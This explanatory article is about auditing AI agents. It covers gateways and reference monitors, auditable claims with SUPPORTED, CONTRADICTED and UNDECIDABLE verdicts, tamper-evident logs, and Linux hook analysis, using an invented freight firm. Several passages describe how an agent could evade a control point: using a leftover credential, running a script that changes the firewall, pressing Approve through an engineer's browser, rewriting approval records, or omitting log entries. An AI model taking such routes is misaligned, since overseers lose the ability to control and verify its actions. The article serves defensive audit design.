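# Proving that every change by an AI agent passed through a control point

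## The control point and the claim that every change passes through it

An AI agent is a language model that acts on other systems through tools. It can read a server's logs, restart a service, send an email or edit a configuration file. A company that lets an agent do this may require a person or a program to authorize the riskier actions first. It will eventually want to tell an auditor or a customer that every consequential change was checked and authorized before it happened. A consequential change here is an action that alters a system's state or sends something out, and that requires authorization under the company's policy.

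### A firewall change, step by step

Calder Freight, an invented firm, uses an AI operations agent to look after its rented cloud servers. The agent may read whatever it needs, but it must get approval from the engineer on duty before changing a firewall rule, which determines which outside machines can connect to which servers.

On 3 March a contractor has to log in to a database server to repair it, but the firewall blocks the contractor's network. The agent works out that the firewall needs a new rule. The agent's language model produces only text, so it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. This request is to let traffic from the address range 203.0.113.0/24 reach port 22, the usual port for remote login, on the database servers. The harness, the software that runs the agent, reads the request, carries it out and returns the result to the model.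 It usually writes the agent's log too.

Calder's harness cannot reach the firewall directly, so it has to send the call to a gateway. Only the gateway is supposed to hold a cloud credential that can change firewall rules. The gateway is the control point, the component that must check a change before it takes effect. The gateway finds no approval, so it holds the call and notifies the engineer. She approves at 14:05, and a separate approval service stores her name, the exact rule and an expiry time of 18:05. That entry is the authorization record, stored evidence that a named party allowed a specified change, written by a component the agent does not control. The gateway compares the call with the record, and because they match, it sends the command to the cloud at 14:06. The technical details follow AWS's *authorize-security-group-ingress*, the command that opens a port in Amazon's cloud.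 The command returns an identifier for the new rule, which makes the change easier to find later.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines a permission as a unit of policy that allows a specific operation, and an approval as an explicit confirmation from a user or reviewer that lets a sensitive operation go ahead. Here, the gateway's cloud account has permission to add any inbound rule, but the engineer's approval allows it to add only one.

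Real products work much like this, but with gaps. Microsoft documents a "review" mode for its operations agent, Azure SRE Agent, in which the agent proposes a change and waits for an administrator to press Approve or Deny. The buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure, so the agent sends emails and Teams posts without approval unless the customer adds separate controls. Incident response plans and scheduled tasks also default to the autonomous mode, in which the agent acts at once and reports afterwards. If a customer's policy counts outgoing email as consequential, the claim that every consequential change passed through approval could therefore be false even with review mode on.

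### Reference monitors and complete mediation

Anderson wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) for the US Air Force, which wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer. The risk was that a legitimate user could write a program to get around the operating system. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a running program makes to data, other programs or devices against what that program's user is allowed to do, including whether the user may only read or also write. The mechanism that implements the monitor must be "tamper proof", must "always be invoked", and must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", so that someone can show it to be correct.

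The third condition came from experience with the operating systems of the time. They had 100,000 instructions or more, much of that code ran with memory protection switched off, and Anderson saw no practical way to validate every path through it. A person could at least finish checking a small mechanism on which everything else depended.

All three conditions apply to Calder's gateway, and each can fail in an ordinary way. If the agent can edit the repository that holds the gateway's configuration, the gateway is not tamper proof. If a deployment pipeline has its own key to the firewall and the agent can start that pipeline, the gateway is not always invoked. If the gateway relies on a second language model to judge whether a change looks reasonable, nobody can analyse the gateway in Anderson's sense, and *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) adds that such a model still receives text the agent controls.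 The same paper rules out the easiest control to add, an instruction in the agent's prompt. The agent's model receives that instruction in the same input as the untrusted documents it should guard against, so a document can override the instruction.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a reference monitor that suspends each tool call an agent makes, computes the state the call would produce, and checks that state against the policy. If the policy forbids the state, the monitor discards it and returns the reason to the agent. Otherwise the tool runs and the new state becomes the current one. For a firewall, this means computing the rule table that would result from the change and checking that table, which can catch two rules that look harmless but together expose a server.

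Three years after Anderson, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) turned "always invoked" into a design principle for whole systems, called complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Most systems have trouble with the requirements this includes. The principle covers initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. It requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. It also calls for suspicion of any shortcut that remembers the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. At Calder, a script that restores last week's firewall configuration after an outage rewrites dozens of rules in a second. If the agent can trigger that script, complete mediation requires the gateway to check those rules too.

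Saltzer and Schroeder describe protection as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. Calder's gateway is such a guard. The claim that every change passes through the gateway is true only if the agent has no other way to make changes.

It is harder to show that every change passes through a control point when an agent makes the changes. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) points out that complete mediation assumed trusted code fixed the stream of requests in advance, whereas an agent's requests come from a statistical model that may be reading hostile text. Zhou and Zhang observe that one action can also set off effects in other tools, in agents to which the first one delegates work, and in outside services. According to *Kairos* (2026), monitors placed where the harness dispatches tool calls cover only the actions an agent declares. Kairos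 instead checks everything entering or leaving the agent's isolated environment. Suppose Calder's agent has a general tool for running scripts, and a script calls the cloud's firewall interface with a key it found on disk. The harness accurately records "run script", but a check on tool calls would miss the call to the firewall. Wei and Xiong conclude that mediation must cover effects rather than interfaces, so the claim to test should be about changes rather than tool calls.

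### The claim written out

Let $C_T$ be the set of consequential changes the agent caused during a period $T$, and let $A$ be the set of authorizations. Write $t_c$ for the time of change $c$ and $t_a$ for the time at which someone issued authorization $a$. The claim is then

$$\forall c \in C_T \;\; \exists a \in A : \;\; \text{covers}(a,c) \;\wedge\; \text{valid}(a,t_c) \;\wedge\; t_a < t_c$$

The claim is that every consequential change in the period has an authorization that covers it, was issued before it, and was valid when the change happened. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) uses a claim of the same form about email, that every in-scope send has a valid grant.

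Checking whether an approval covers a change means comparing their details. The engineer approved opening port 22 to 203.0.113.0/24, a range of 256 addresses, so the approval doesn't cover a rule that opens port 22 to the whole internet. The policy has to define whether an approval also permits narrower changes, such as a rule for a single address in that range, or only the exact change described. Matching the text isn't enough, because AWS rewrites the range 100.68.0.18/18 as 100.68.0.0/18, so an approval and a change can look different but describe the same addresses. A more common failure is that the approval covers an earlier version of the action, because the agent shows the engineer one rule, learns something new, and submits another. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes this among its reasons for checking at the last moment.

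"Valid when it happened" deals with approvals that have gone stale. An approval can expire, the engineer can withdraw it, or circumstances can change so that it no longer applies, even while the agent's general permissions stay the same. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a trading agent with standing permission to place orders of up to $10,000. That permission can remain in force while the authorization for one order lapses because something it relied on has changed. The check therefore has to happen when the change takes effect. That moment needs a definition, because AWS warns of a small delay before a new rule reaches the servers. The time when the cloud accepted the command is a sensible choice.

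The condition $t_a < t_c$ is needed to rule out backdated approvals. Suppose the agent opens the port at 14:06 without asking, and at 17:00 an engineer files an approval marked as valid from 14:00. The approval covers the change and its stated validity includes 14:06, so only the time of issue shows that it was filed after the change.

The order of the quantifiers also matters. "For every change there is an authorization" allows each change to have its own authorization or many changes to share one. Sharing may be fine, as when a person approves a batch of twenty named rules at once. But a single entry reading "the agent may change firewall rules" would cover everything the agent ever does to the firewall, and the claim would be true but worthless. How strong the claim is depends on how narrow the policy requires $a$ to be. If each approval should be used only once, the policy has to add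 that condition, because the formula does not contain it.

The formula can also be satisfied without complete mediation. If the agent used a leftover key to add exactly the rule that the engineer had approved at 14:05, the change would meet every condition but still bypass the gateway. To claim that a change "passed through the control point", an organization needs evidence that it went through the gateway as well as a matching approval.

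The claim is hard to prove because it covers every change. $C_T$ contains all the changes that happened, including any that nobody recorded. Finding an approval for each of a thousand logged changes establishes the claim for those thousand, but doesn't show that there were no others. Even an unaltered log can lack entries, which matters when choosing records. Saltzer and Schroeder called the prevention of all unauthorized use a "negative kind of requirement", hard to prove because one must show that every possible threat has been anticipated. No number of approved changes proves the claim, but a single change with no approval refutes it, provided the approval records are complete enough that a missing record reliably means there was no approval. Experts who look for every route miss some. In *Governed MCP*, Son (2026) withdrew an earlier claim of "123 paths, 100% mediated" after a recount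 of 59 paths found six that reached resources with no check.

### Checked, right, harmless

The claim that every change was authorized means only that each change was checked. It doesn't mean that the check reached the right answer or that the change did no harm, though people often take it to mean that nothing went wrong.

Suppose the contractor's address range in Calder's supplier directory is out of date and now belongs to someone else. The agent looks it up, the engineer approves what she sees, and the gateway enforces her approval, so the change passes the check even though the address range is wrong. *Agenra* (2026), a language and monitor for authorizing agents' tool calls, acknowledges this limit. A compromised directory can return the wrong address while the monitor correctly follows its lookup rule, and no monitor can enforce a requirement missing from the policy. *Proof-Carrying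 Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires an agent to supply a mathematical proof with each tool call, which is about as strict as a control point gets, but concedes that enforcing an agreement's clauses cannot fix clauses that are wrong.

A right decision can also end badly. The address range can be correct and the approval sensible, but a thief may have the contractor's laptop. Conversely, if the agent closes an unused port without asking anyone, the firm is safer, but the claim that every change passed through the control point is false. Wu and colleagues similarly caution that a positive decision in their scheme does not establish that the human's intent was captured correctly, that the evidence was true or that the outcome was good.

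The claim is worth proving even if it sounds modest, because the other two questions are much harder to ask about a change that nobody checked. Such a change leaves no decision to review and perhaps no record that it took place.

### Before the fact and after it

One way to support the claim is to show in advance that no route to the firewall avoids the gateway. *AID-Guard* (2026), a gateway design for agents that act with delegated authority, requires every credential, endpoint, process and socket that can produce the protected effect to lead through the checking component or an equivalent check. At Calder, someone would list every account, key and pipeline that can change a firewall rule and show that the agent cannot use any of them except through the gateway. This has to be shown however good the gateway is, because whether every path crosses it depends on the deployment. Wu and colleagues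 make the same point about their own boundary, which they define as the last point at which a proposed action can still be denied.

The other way is reconciliation, which means comparing what happened with what was authorized and explaining every item that appears on only one side. Calder would look for an approval for each firewall change in the cloud provider's own list for March, then look for the change that each approval led to. It could also compare the firewall's current state with its approved description to find any differences, known as drift.

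Saltzer and Schroeder called a version of the after-the-fact approach "compromise recording" and compared it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet, which a thief can get into but not without leaving visible damage. They thought the approach rarely suited computers, because a clever intruder can undo logical damage and erase the record of tampering. This objection is weaker when another company keeps the record and the agent cannot edit it, but it still applies because the agent may have acted somewhere that company does not record.

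An organization needs both an advance argument that every change must pass through the control point and a later reconciliation of actual changes against the control point's log. The argument holds only for the routes somebody thought of and the configuration at the time, so a forgotten key can defeat it unnoticed. Reconciliation can expose the key, but only after it has been used to make a change, such as opening a port, and only if that change left a trace in a record that somebody compares with the log.

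## Which records can support or refute the claim

Suppose Calder gives an auditor the agent's own log for March, and every firewall change in it has an approval beside it. Unapproved changes could still be missing from the log, because an agent that skipped an approval could also have skipped the log entry. Zhao and colleagues prove that, under a simple model of who writes what, an agent's own log can never support the claim that every change passed through a control point, even if nobody has tampered with the log. They also work out which other records would change this result.

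### Fixing the claim before reading any records

Zhao and colleagues call a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the records needed to settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for turning those records into a verdict

The definition adapts ISAE 3000, an international standard for engagements in which a practitioner checks an organization's statement about itself. Before accepting the work, the practitioner asks whether suitable criteria exist and whether the evidence can be obtained. The claim "our agent is safe" fails at this stage, before anyone examines a log.

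In the paper's example, a firm uses an agent to summarize documents and email them, and states that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address from 1 to 31 March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. This version promises less because it leaves out emails without attachments, and because P-7 lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. A customer who read only the original sentence would probably not guess either limit.

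An operator that defines the claim's terms after seeing the records can choose definitions that fit them. For example, if Calder found an unapproved firewall rule from an emergency repair, it could decide that emergency repairs had never counted as consequential changes.

The paper's decision rule has three verdicts. The claim is CONTRADICTED when the records show that an action within its scope violated the policy. If the violation is an absence, such as a missing approval, the record that should hold the approval must also be complete for the relevant period. The claim is SUPPORTED when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and all of those actions complied with the policy. Otherwise it is UNDECIDABLE, and the auditor names the missing record. This verdict doesn't suggest that the agent did anything wrong.

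In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had already used a similar scheme for single actions, which could comply with a policy, violate it or be undecidable. They proved that if a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contain, the result is undecidable no matter how many events the log holds. If Calder's records give the time and tool for each firewall change but never the address range, nobody can tell from them whether an approval for one range covered the change. Proving a claim about a whole month requires records with the necessary fields and evidence that no action is missing.

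### One email claim, five sets of records

In the email case, the agent, an authorization server and a mail gateway each keep their own log. The authorization server, which the firm's identity team maintains, issues permissions called grants and logs each one. Every external email must pass through the mail gateway, which logs deliveries for the IT department. P-7 requires each email to be covered by a grant that names its recipient and its attachment's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email.

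Zhao and colleagues invented the records for teaching and ran no agent. They vary the evidence through five states, A to E.

In state A the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step and allows email to any domain, although the task involves a single outside lawyer. The configuration shows what the agent could do but contains no emails, so the claim about March is UNDECIDABLE.

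In State B, the agent's log lists a grant for email tx-19. The server's log shows that a user approved that grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and attachment hash. The gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15 with a matching hash that it had computed itself. This email met the policy, but proving the claim about March still requires the same match for every other delivery that month.

State C is the most instructive for anyone who relies on an Approve button. The agent sent the email tx-23 to a press address after a user clicked a confirmation in its chat interface. The gateway logged the delivery, but the server's log has no grant for tx-23, and that log is complete for the period in which a grant could have existed. The claim is therefore CONTRADICTED. The user may have intended to send the email, but a confirmation recorded by the agent's own interface doesn't satisfy P-7, which requires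 a grant from the server.

The email tx-31 is in state D. The agent's log entry for it names no grant and lacks a correlation identifier, a value written into several records so that entries about the same action can be joined. The server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. A grant may have existed and its record may have been lost with the log, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. The auditor marks the email UNDECIDABLE and reports the lost log as a record-keeping failure.

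In state E the agent's log is signed and passes every integrity check. It contains three emails, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The signature authenticates the three entries but doesn't show whether the agent sent a fourth email. The agent may have sent it by a path that its log doesn't cover, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The claim covers only emails that the agent sent, so the lack of a matching grant doesn't by itself prove a violation. The verdict for this email remains UNDECIDABLE until another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected to it, identifies the sender.

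States C and E together show how an incomplete log can prevent a CONTRADICTED verdict. The agent logged tx-23, and the claim was CONTRADICTED. Had it not logged that email, the auditor could not have determined who sent it, and the verdict would have been UNDECIDABLE. An organization that treats UNDECIDABLE as a pass therefore rewards agents for incomplete logging. Giving the agent an account that no person uses removes much of the problem, because the gateway's record can then link an email to the agent without the agent's log.

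### Two histories that leave the same records

The proofs assume two kinds of record writer. The audited party, which is the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may omit an action, but it never records one it did not take. An independent writer, such as the gateway, is outside the audited party's control. It accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter or forge those records.

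A "world" is one possible history of the period, including the records it left behind. A decision rule uses only the records and returns SUPPORTED, CONTRADICTED or UNDECIDABLE. It is sound if it returns SUPPORTED only in worlds where the claim is true and CONTRADICTED only in worlds where the claim is false. A rule that always returned UNDECIDABLE would be sound but useless, so we need to know when a sound rule can return one of the other two answers.

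The central lemma takes two worlds, $w_1$ and $w_2$, with the same records. Write $R(w)$ for the records that the rule $f$ reads in world $w$. Then

$$R(w_1) = R(w_2) \;\Rightarrow\; f(R(w_1)) = f(R(w_2))$$

If the claim holds in $w_1$ and fails in $w_2$, SUPPORTED would be wrong in $w_2$ and CONTRADICTED would be wrong in $w_1$. The rule must return the same verdict in both, so the verdict must be UNDECIDABLE.

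Suppose an agent's log contains two emails, $a$ and $b$, each with a valid grant. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third, $c$, without a grant and left it out of the log. An auditor who has only the agent's log cannot tell which happened. An auditor who also has the gateway's log can, because that log contains $c$ if and only if the agent sent it.

The paper proves that one unapproved action is enough to refute the claim. Suppose the records show that the agent sent $c$, and the complete grant log has no grant covering it. Under the model, $c$ really happened, and any grant covering it would be in the log. The claim is therefore false in every world that fits these records, so CONTRADICTED is correct even if the auditor knows nothing about the rest of the month.

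Three corollaries give conditions without which no sound rule can return SUPPORTED.

**Coverage.** Suppose that in any world the agent could have taken one more action that violates the policy without changing the independent records. Take any world where the claim holds and add such an action, which the agent leaves out of its log. The claim now fails but the records are the same, so by the lemma the verdict is UNDECIDABLE. An agent's log on its own always has this problem. The gateway's log avoids it only if every external email passes through the gateway. If the agent can also send mail through a website, it can send the extra email that way, and the same argument applies.

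**Authorization.** Suppose the policy requires a person to approve each action together with the details that determine its effect. If the independent records don't show this approval for some action, the same records could exist even if nobody gave it, and the agent's log may still contain the word "approved". An independent record that omits one of those details has the same weakness. If Calder's approval service stored only "firewall change approved", the engineer might have approved port 443 while the agent opened port 22.

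A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries since they were written, and it is complete if it contains every event it should. Signing the agent's log, chaining its entries together or giving a third party proof of them cannot justify a verdict of SUPPORTED if the agent can act without leaving an independent record. An action missing from the log changes none of the existing entries, so every check still passes.

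All three conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

### What the proofs take for granted

The conclusions depend most on the assumption that independent writers are accurate. Real gateways drop log entries, and a server can record an event under the wrong account. If the authorization server failed to log a grant, an approved email would look unapproved, and an auditor who believed the log was complete would wrongly report a violation. Accurate logs can also be incomplete, as in state D, where an hour of the server log is missing even though every surviving entry might be correct.

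It is easier to keep a complete log of grants than of actions. A grant exists only if the authorization server issues it, so the server can be built to write the log entry in the same step. But an agent can send an email or change a firewall through a route that isn't logged.

Auditors should be equally skeptical of claims that a record is independent. In the email case, the identity team and the IT department supply the independent records, and both work for the firm whose claim is being audited. Having these departments keep the records protects them from the agent and the team that runs it, but an outside customer still has to trust that neither department edited its log before exporting it. For an operations agent, independence also depends on which systems the agent can access. Calder's agent looks after the company's servers, and if one of them holds the approval service's database,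 the agent may be able to rewrite the records used to check its changes.

The model also holds only if an approval recorded under someone's account came from that person. If the agent can control the engineer's browser while she is signed in, it could press Approve itself, and the server would record a valid grant in her name.

Another assumption is that the audited party may omit records but never invents them. Financial auditors treat omission and invention as separate problems. According to Zhao and colleagues, the auditing standard ISA 315 separates occurrence, meaning that recorded events happened, from completeness, meaning that every event was recorded. To test occurrence, an auditor starts from an entry in the books and looks for outside evidence of it. To test completeness, the auditor starts from an outside source, such as a third party's confirmation, and looks for the matching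 entry. If the three logged emails in state E all match deliveries at the gateway, the log passes the occurrence test, but it fails the completeness test if the agent also sent the fourth.

The model assumes that the agent's records contain no invented actions, so it takes occurrence for granted and concentrates on completeness, meaning whether every action was recorded. This assumption favors the agent, because a record can be false. A harness might log an email as sent before the mail server rejects it, and an AI model that writes its own account of a task can include a step it never took.

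The corollaries still hold without the assumption that the agent never invents log entries. Each corollary needs only one alternative history with the same records, and allowing invented entries adds possible histories without removing any, so the claims that were impossible to support remain impossible to support. The proposition is weaker where it depends on the agent's own log. In state C, only the agent's entry for tx-23 shows that the agent sent the email, rather than a person using the same account. If the agent could have invented that entry, the verdict would become UNDECIDABLE until the gateway identified the sender. An agent has little reason to invent evidence against itself, so most auditors would probably still believe the entry, but they would be relying on a judgment about motive that isn't part of the proof.

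The verdicts do not depend on scale. One unapproved email contradicts the March claim whether the agent sent ten emails or ten thousand, while a financial auditor would ask whether the error was large enough to matter. Zhao and colleagues deliberately leave out materiality and sampling, which is right for a claim containing the word "every". An organization that can tolerate a few exceptions should claim a rate instead.

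Nobody has yet measured how well auditors would apply the method. Zhao and colleagues describe a suitable test but did not run it. Researchers would plant known violations, delete some of the records, re-sign a shortened log and count the wrong verdicts.

### Why a missing entry leaves no break in a hash chain

Vendors often offer tamper-evident logs as audit trails, so it helps to know exactly what these logs detect. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different string, and finding two inputs with the same string is infeasible in practice. In a hash chain, each entry $e_i$ stores the hash of the entry before it:

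$$e_i.\text{prev} = H(e_{i-1})$$

If someone edits the address range in entry 2 of Calder's log, the hash of entry 2 changes and no longer matches the value stored in entry 3. The forger can correct entry 3, but this changes its hash, so entry 4 needs correcting too, and so on to the end of the log.

A computer can make all those corrections in a moment, because anyone can calculate a hash. Digital signatures make this harder. The log's writer signs entries with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures, so a forger without the private key can't sign altered entries. But the writer can still rewrite the whole chain and sign it again. To make such a rewrite detectable, the writer can give an outside party a checkpoint, which is the latest hash in the chain. A rewritten chain will not reproduce that hash. In state E nobody outside the firm held a checkpoint,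 so even a log that passed every check could have been rewritten later.

Hash chains, entry numbers and outside checkpoints don't reveal a change that was never logged. Suppose the agent makes three changes and the harness logs only the first and third. The entry for the third change stores the hash of the entry before it in the log, which is the entry for the first change, so every link matches. Numbering the entries doesn't expose the gap, because the harness numbers only the entries it writes, and these two are numbered 1 and 2. An outside checkpoint would preserve the hash of a log with two entries.

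Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, give a good picture of what tamper evidence can achieve. Their recorder writes a structured entry for each tool call and chains the entries together. It then groups them into batches and hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash, called the Merkle root, represents the batch. With 100 entries in a batch, an auditor can confirm that one of them belongs to it by working through about seven hashes. The recorder combines each batch's root $M_t$ with the previous batch's result,

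$$R_t = H(M_t \parallel R_{t-1})$$

and publishes $R_t$ on a public blockchain. Outsiders can then check an entry against a value that the operator can no longer change, provided the operator gives them the entry and the hashes that connect it to the root.

To see what each layer contributed, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions. Plain logging caught nothing. The hash chain caught every reordering and nine out of ten edits and deletions. It missed changes to the last entry, which has no successor to store its hash. Adding the batch hashes caught those too. Only publication on the blockchain caught forks, in which an operator keeps two versions of the log and shows different ones to different people. Both versions are internally consistent, so neither looks wrong until someone compares it with the published value. The complete system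 caught all four kinds of tampering with no false alarms. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-fee network. These results come from planted tampering on synthetic data, but they match what the mathematics predicts.

A recorder like this would prevent Calder from quietly deleting an embarrassing firewall change after an incident, or showing one log to its insurer and another to its auditor. Bindschaedler and colleagues say explicitly that they do not aim to guarantee a complete log. An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry, and the blockchain preserves the incomplete log as reliably as it would a complete one. They also warn that once an attacker controls the machine running the agent, nobody can trust new entries, although earlier ones remain protected. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment, *Hearsay*, in which a hash chain over a harness's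 own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

### What the EU AI Act and the IETF draft require of logs

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. They must be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. These include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results.

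The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed it because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation did not change the wording of Article 12.

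Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its purpose, and one that maintains a freight company's servers may well fall outside the category. Even where Article 12 applies, it doesn't require tamper evidence or specify which records would settle a claim about approvals, who should write them or whether anyone outside the operator should hold a copy. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format with hash chains and optional signatures to address the Act's requirements. This would strengthen the logs' integrity but wouldn't reveal an action that was never recorded.

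A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, addresses authorization more directly. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) describe how existing identity standards can apply to agents. An IETF working group adopted the draft, and in September 2026 replaced it with one called AI Identity Management System (AIMS). The July text (IETF, 2026) contains the rule that decides state C. A confirmation in the agent's interface is not authorization by itself, and the agent must tie it to a grant from the authorization server. AIMS keeps this rule, according to the text Zhao and colleagues quote. According to the July text, asking a user for confirmation during a task may need more design work, and this is when operations agents tend to need approval.

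Both versions require tamper-evident audit records with at least seven kinds of information, including the agent's identity, the person or system it acts for, the tool, the requested action, the authorization decision and a correlation identifier. Zhao and colleagues point out that the list omits the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. A log could therefore meet the minimum by recording that the agent asked to add a firewall rule and the server allowed it, without the port or address range needed to check whether the approval covered the change.

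The drafts also let each organization set its own policy and criteria for compliance. This is reasonable, since a standards body can't know which of Calder's firewall changes are risky, but an organization can therefore follow AIMS and still have no auditable claim. AIMS creates no legal duty. It is also a work in progress and can change, so a company that says it follows AIMS should name the revision.

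In another IETF draft, on audit architecture, every participant in a task writes its own records, and logging by an independent third party is optional. For future guidance, Zhao and colleagues propose that each deployment name a second system, such as a gateway or an authorization server, to record each class of consequential action, and routinely reconcile that system's records with the agent's.

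## Showing in advance that no route avoids the control point

Before relying on reconciliation, Calder would like to show that its agent can change the firewall only through the gateway. Researchers tried to show something very similar about the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Unlike Calder, they had the complete source code of the system they were checking.

### Searching the Linux kernel for paths without a check

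In the early 2000s, Linux developers were adding Linux Security Modules (LSM), a framework that puts checks called hooks at many places in the kernel's code. When a program asks to move to a new position in a file, for example, the kernel finds the file, calls a hook, and continues only if the hook allows it. The developers placed the hooks by hand, deep inside the kernel rather than at the boundary where programs make their requests. A hook right next to an operation checks the same object that the operation uses, which makes it harder to swap in another object after the check. But there is no single entrance to inspect, and any kernel function might touch protected data without calling a hook.

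Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, searched for such functions. They first defined what needed a check. A controlled object is a piece of kernel data of one of twelve types, including files, running processes and network sockets. A controlled operation reads or writes a field of a controlled object. The hooks achieve complete mediation if a hook always runs on an object before any controlled operation does. For each variable that holds a controlled object, the team set out seven steps:

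1. Find the function that gives the variable its initial value.
2. Find every controlled operation on the variable, and the functions that contain them.
3. Find the function that calls a hook on the variable.
4. Confirm that any controlled operations in that function come after the hook.
5. Confirm that nothing assigns a different object to the variable after the hook. If something does, start again from that assignment.
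6. Trace every chain of function calls from the initial value to the controlled operations.
7. Confirm that every chain includes a hook.

The team followed objects from function to function with CQUAL, a tool that lets programmers add their own labels to the types in a C program. They defined two labels, "checked" and "unchecked". An unchecked object can't be passed to a function that requires a checked one, but a checked object can be passed to any function. Each local variable that holds a controlled object starts as unchecked. A function that performs a controlled operation on one of its inputs requires that input to be checked. After a hook approves an object, the rest of that function refers to the object through a new variable labelled checked.

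Suppose `find_file` looks up a file, `authorize` calls a hook on it, and `write_data` writes to it. If the file always goes through `authorize`, it reaches `write_data` as checked and CQUAL reports nothing. If other code passes the file straight from `find_file` to `write_data`, it arrives unchecked and CQUAL reports a type error. CQUAL reads the code without running it, so it can find a missing check on a path that no program has ever used.

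The kernel was too large to label by hand, so the team modified a compiler to find where labels were needed and wrote scripts to insert them. On a 667 MHz computer, building the kernel took about 30 minutes and running CQUAL took another 10. The team later ran the same tools on a newer kernel with little manual work, which is useful because any new release can add an unchecked path.

The analysis covered four parts of Linux 2.4.9: the file system, memory management, networking, and communication between processes. It produced 524 type errors, 431 of them in networking. Most were false alarms. Many came from functions that only prepare an object for use or count references to it, and these operations don't require permission. After the team identified these functions by hand and excluded them, 126 errors remained.

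One error was an exploitable flaw in file locking. A program identifies an open file to the kernel by a number. The kernel looked up the file for that number and called a hook on it, then passed the number instead of the file to the next function, which looked up the file again. Between the two lookups, another part of the same program could make the number refer to a different file, so the hook could approve one file and the kernel could lock another. The LSM developers fixed the flaw.

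Calder's gateway could have the same flaw. If it compared the approval with a draft rule in a shared folder and then read the folder again to build the cloud command, the agent could edit the draft between the two reads. The gateway has to send the exact command it checked.

Zhang and colleagues could not have proved complete mediation even if CQUAL had reported no errors. They left out global variables, which accounted for less than 2% of controlled objects. They also knew that CQUAL could miss errors when code took an object out of a field of another and assigned it to a checked variable, because it treated the extracted object as checked too. Finally, they assumed that programs reach protected data only through the twelve types they had chosen.

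### Testing only the paths that programs use

Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang also monitored the kernel as it ran. In *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (2002), they recorded hooks and controlled operations, then looked for inconsistencies. They assumed that the developers had placed most hooks correctly, so they treated an operation as suspicious if it was checked in one situation but not in another. Recording one in every 20 requests to the kernel slowed a benchmark by slightly over 10%.

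This method found a system call with no hook. It was an old version, kept in the kernel for compatibility, of the call that sets which groups a process belongs to. The current version did have a hook. Linux's standard library no longer offered the old call, so the team wrote an assembly program to show that the hole was real. Old, unused interfaces are easy to forget, but an agent that can write its own code can still call them.

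A runtime test reveals only what the system does during the test. One standard benchmark exercised about 20% of the kernel's code. Ordinary programs would be unlikely to expose the file-locking flaw, because they have no reason to swap files halfway through a request. A month in which every firewall change at Calder went through the gateway is also a runtime test. If the records are complete, it shows that the agent used no other route that month, but the agent may still have one.

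Two decades later, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Permission Check Analysis for Linux Kernel*, applied a tool called PeX to Linux 4.18.5, which had 15.8 million lines. No official document lists which kernel functions need which checks, so PeX infers this from the code. It looks for function calls that the kernel can reach only by passing a permission check, and treats the called functions as privileged. It then searches for paths that reach those functions without the check.

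PeX's main difficulty was indirect calls, where the function to call is known only when the kernel runs. The source code contained about 115,000 of them. PeX worked out the possible destinations for 92%, leaving about 9,000 that it couldn't follow.

The final version produced 1,879 groups of warnings. The researchers reviewed them by hand and reported 45 errors, some of which were redundant checks rather than missing ones. Kernel developers confirmed 17 of the errors. One was a missing check on the random number generator, which many encryption programs rely on. The developers declined to fix some of the others because they considered them harmless or intentional.

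It is hard to say how many errors PeX missed, because there was no complete list of errors to compare its results with. PeX identifies a function as privileged only if at least one path to it contains a check, so it overlooks privileged functions that are never checked. It can also miss protected data that the kernel changes directly, without calling a privileged function.

### Letting only one component make the change

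Calder's agent might reach the firewall through cloud accounts, networks and other companies' software, and nobody has the source code for all of it. It is more practical to remove every credential that could make the change, except the one the control point holds.

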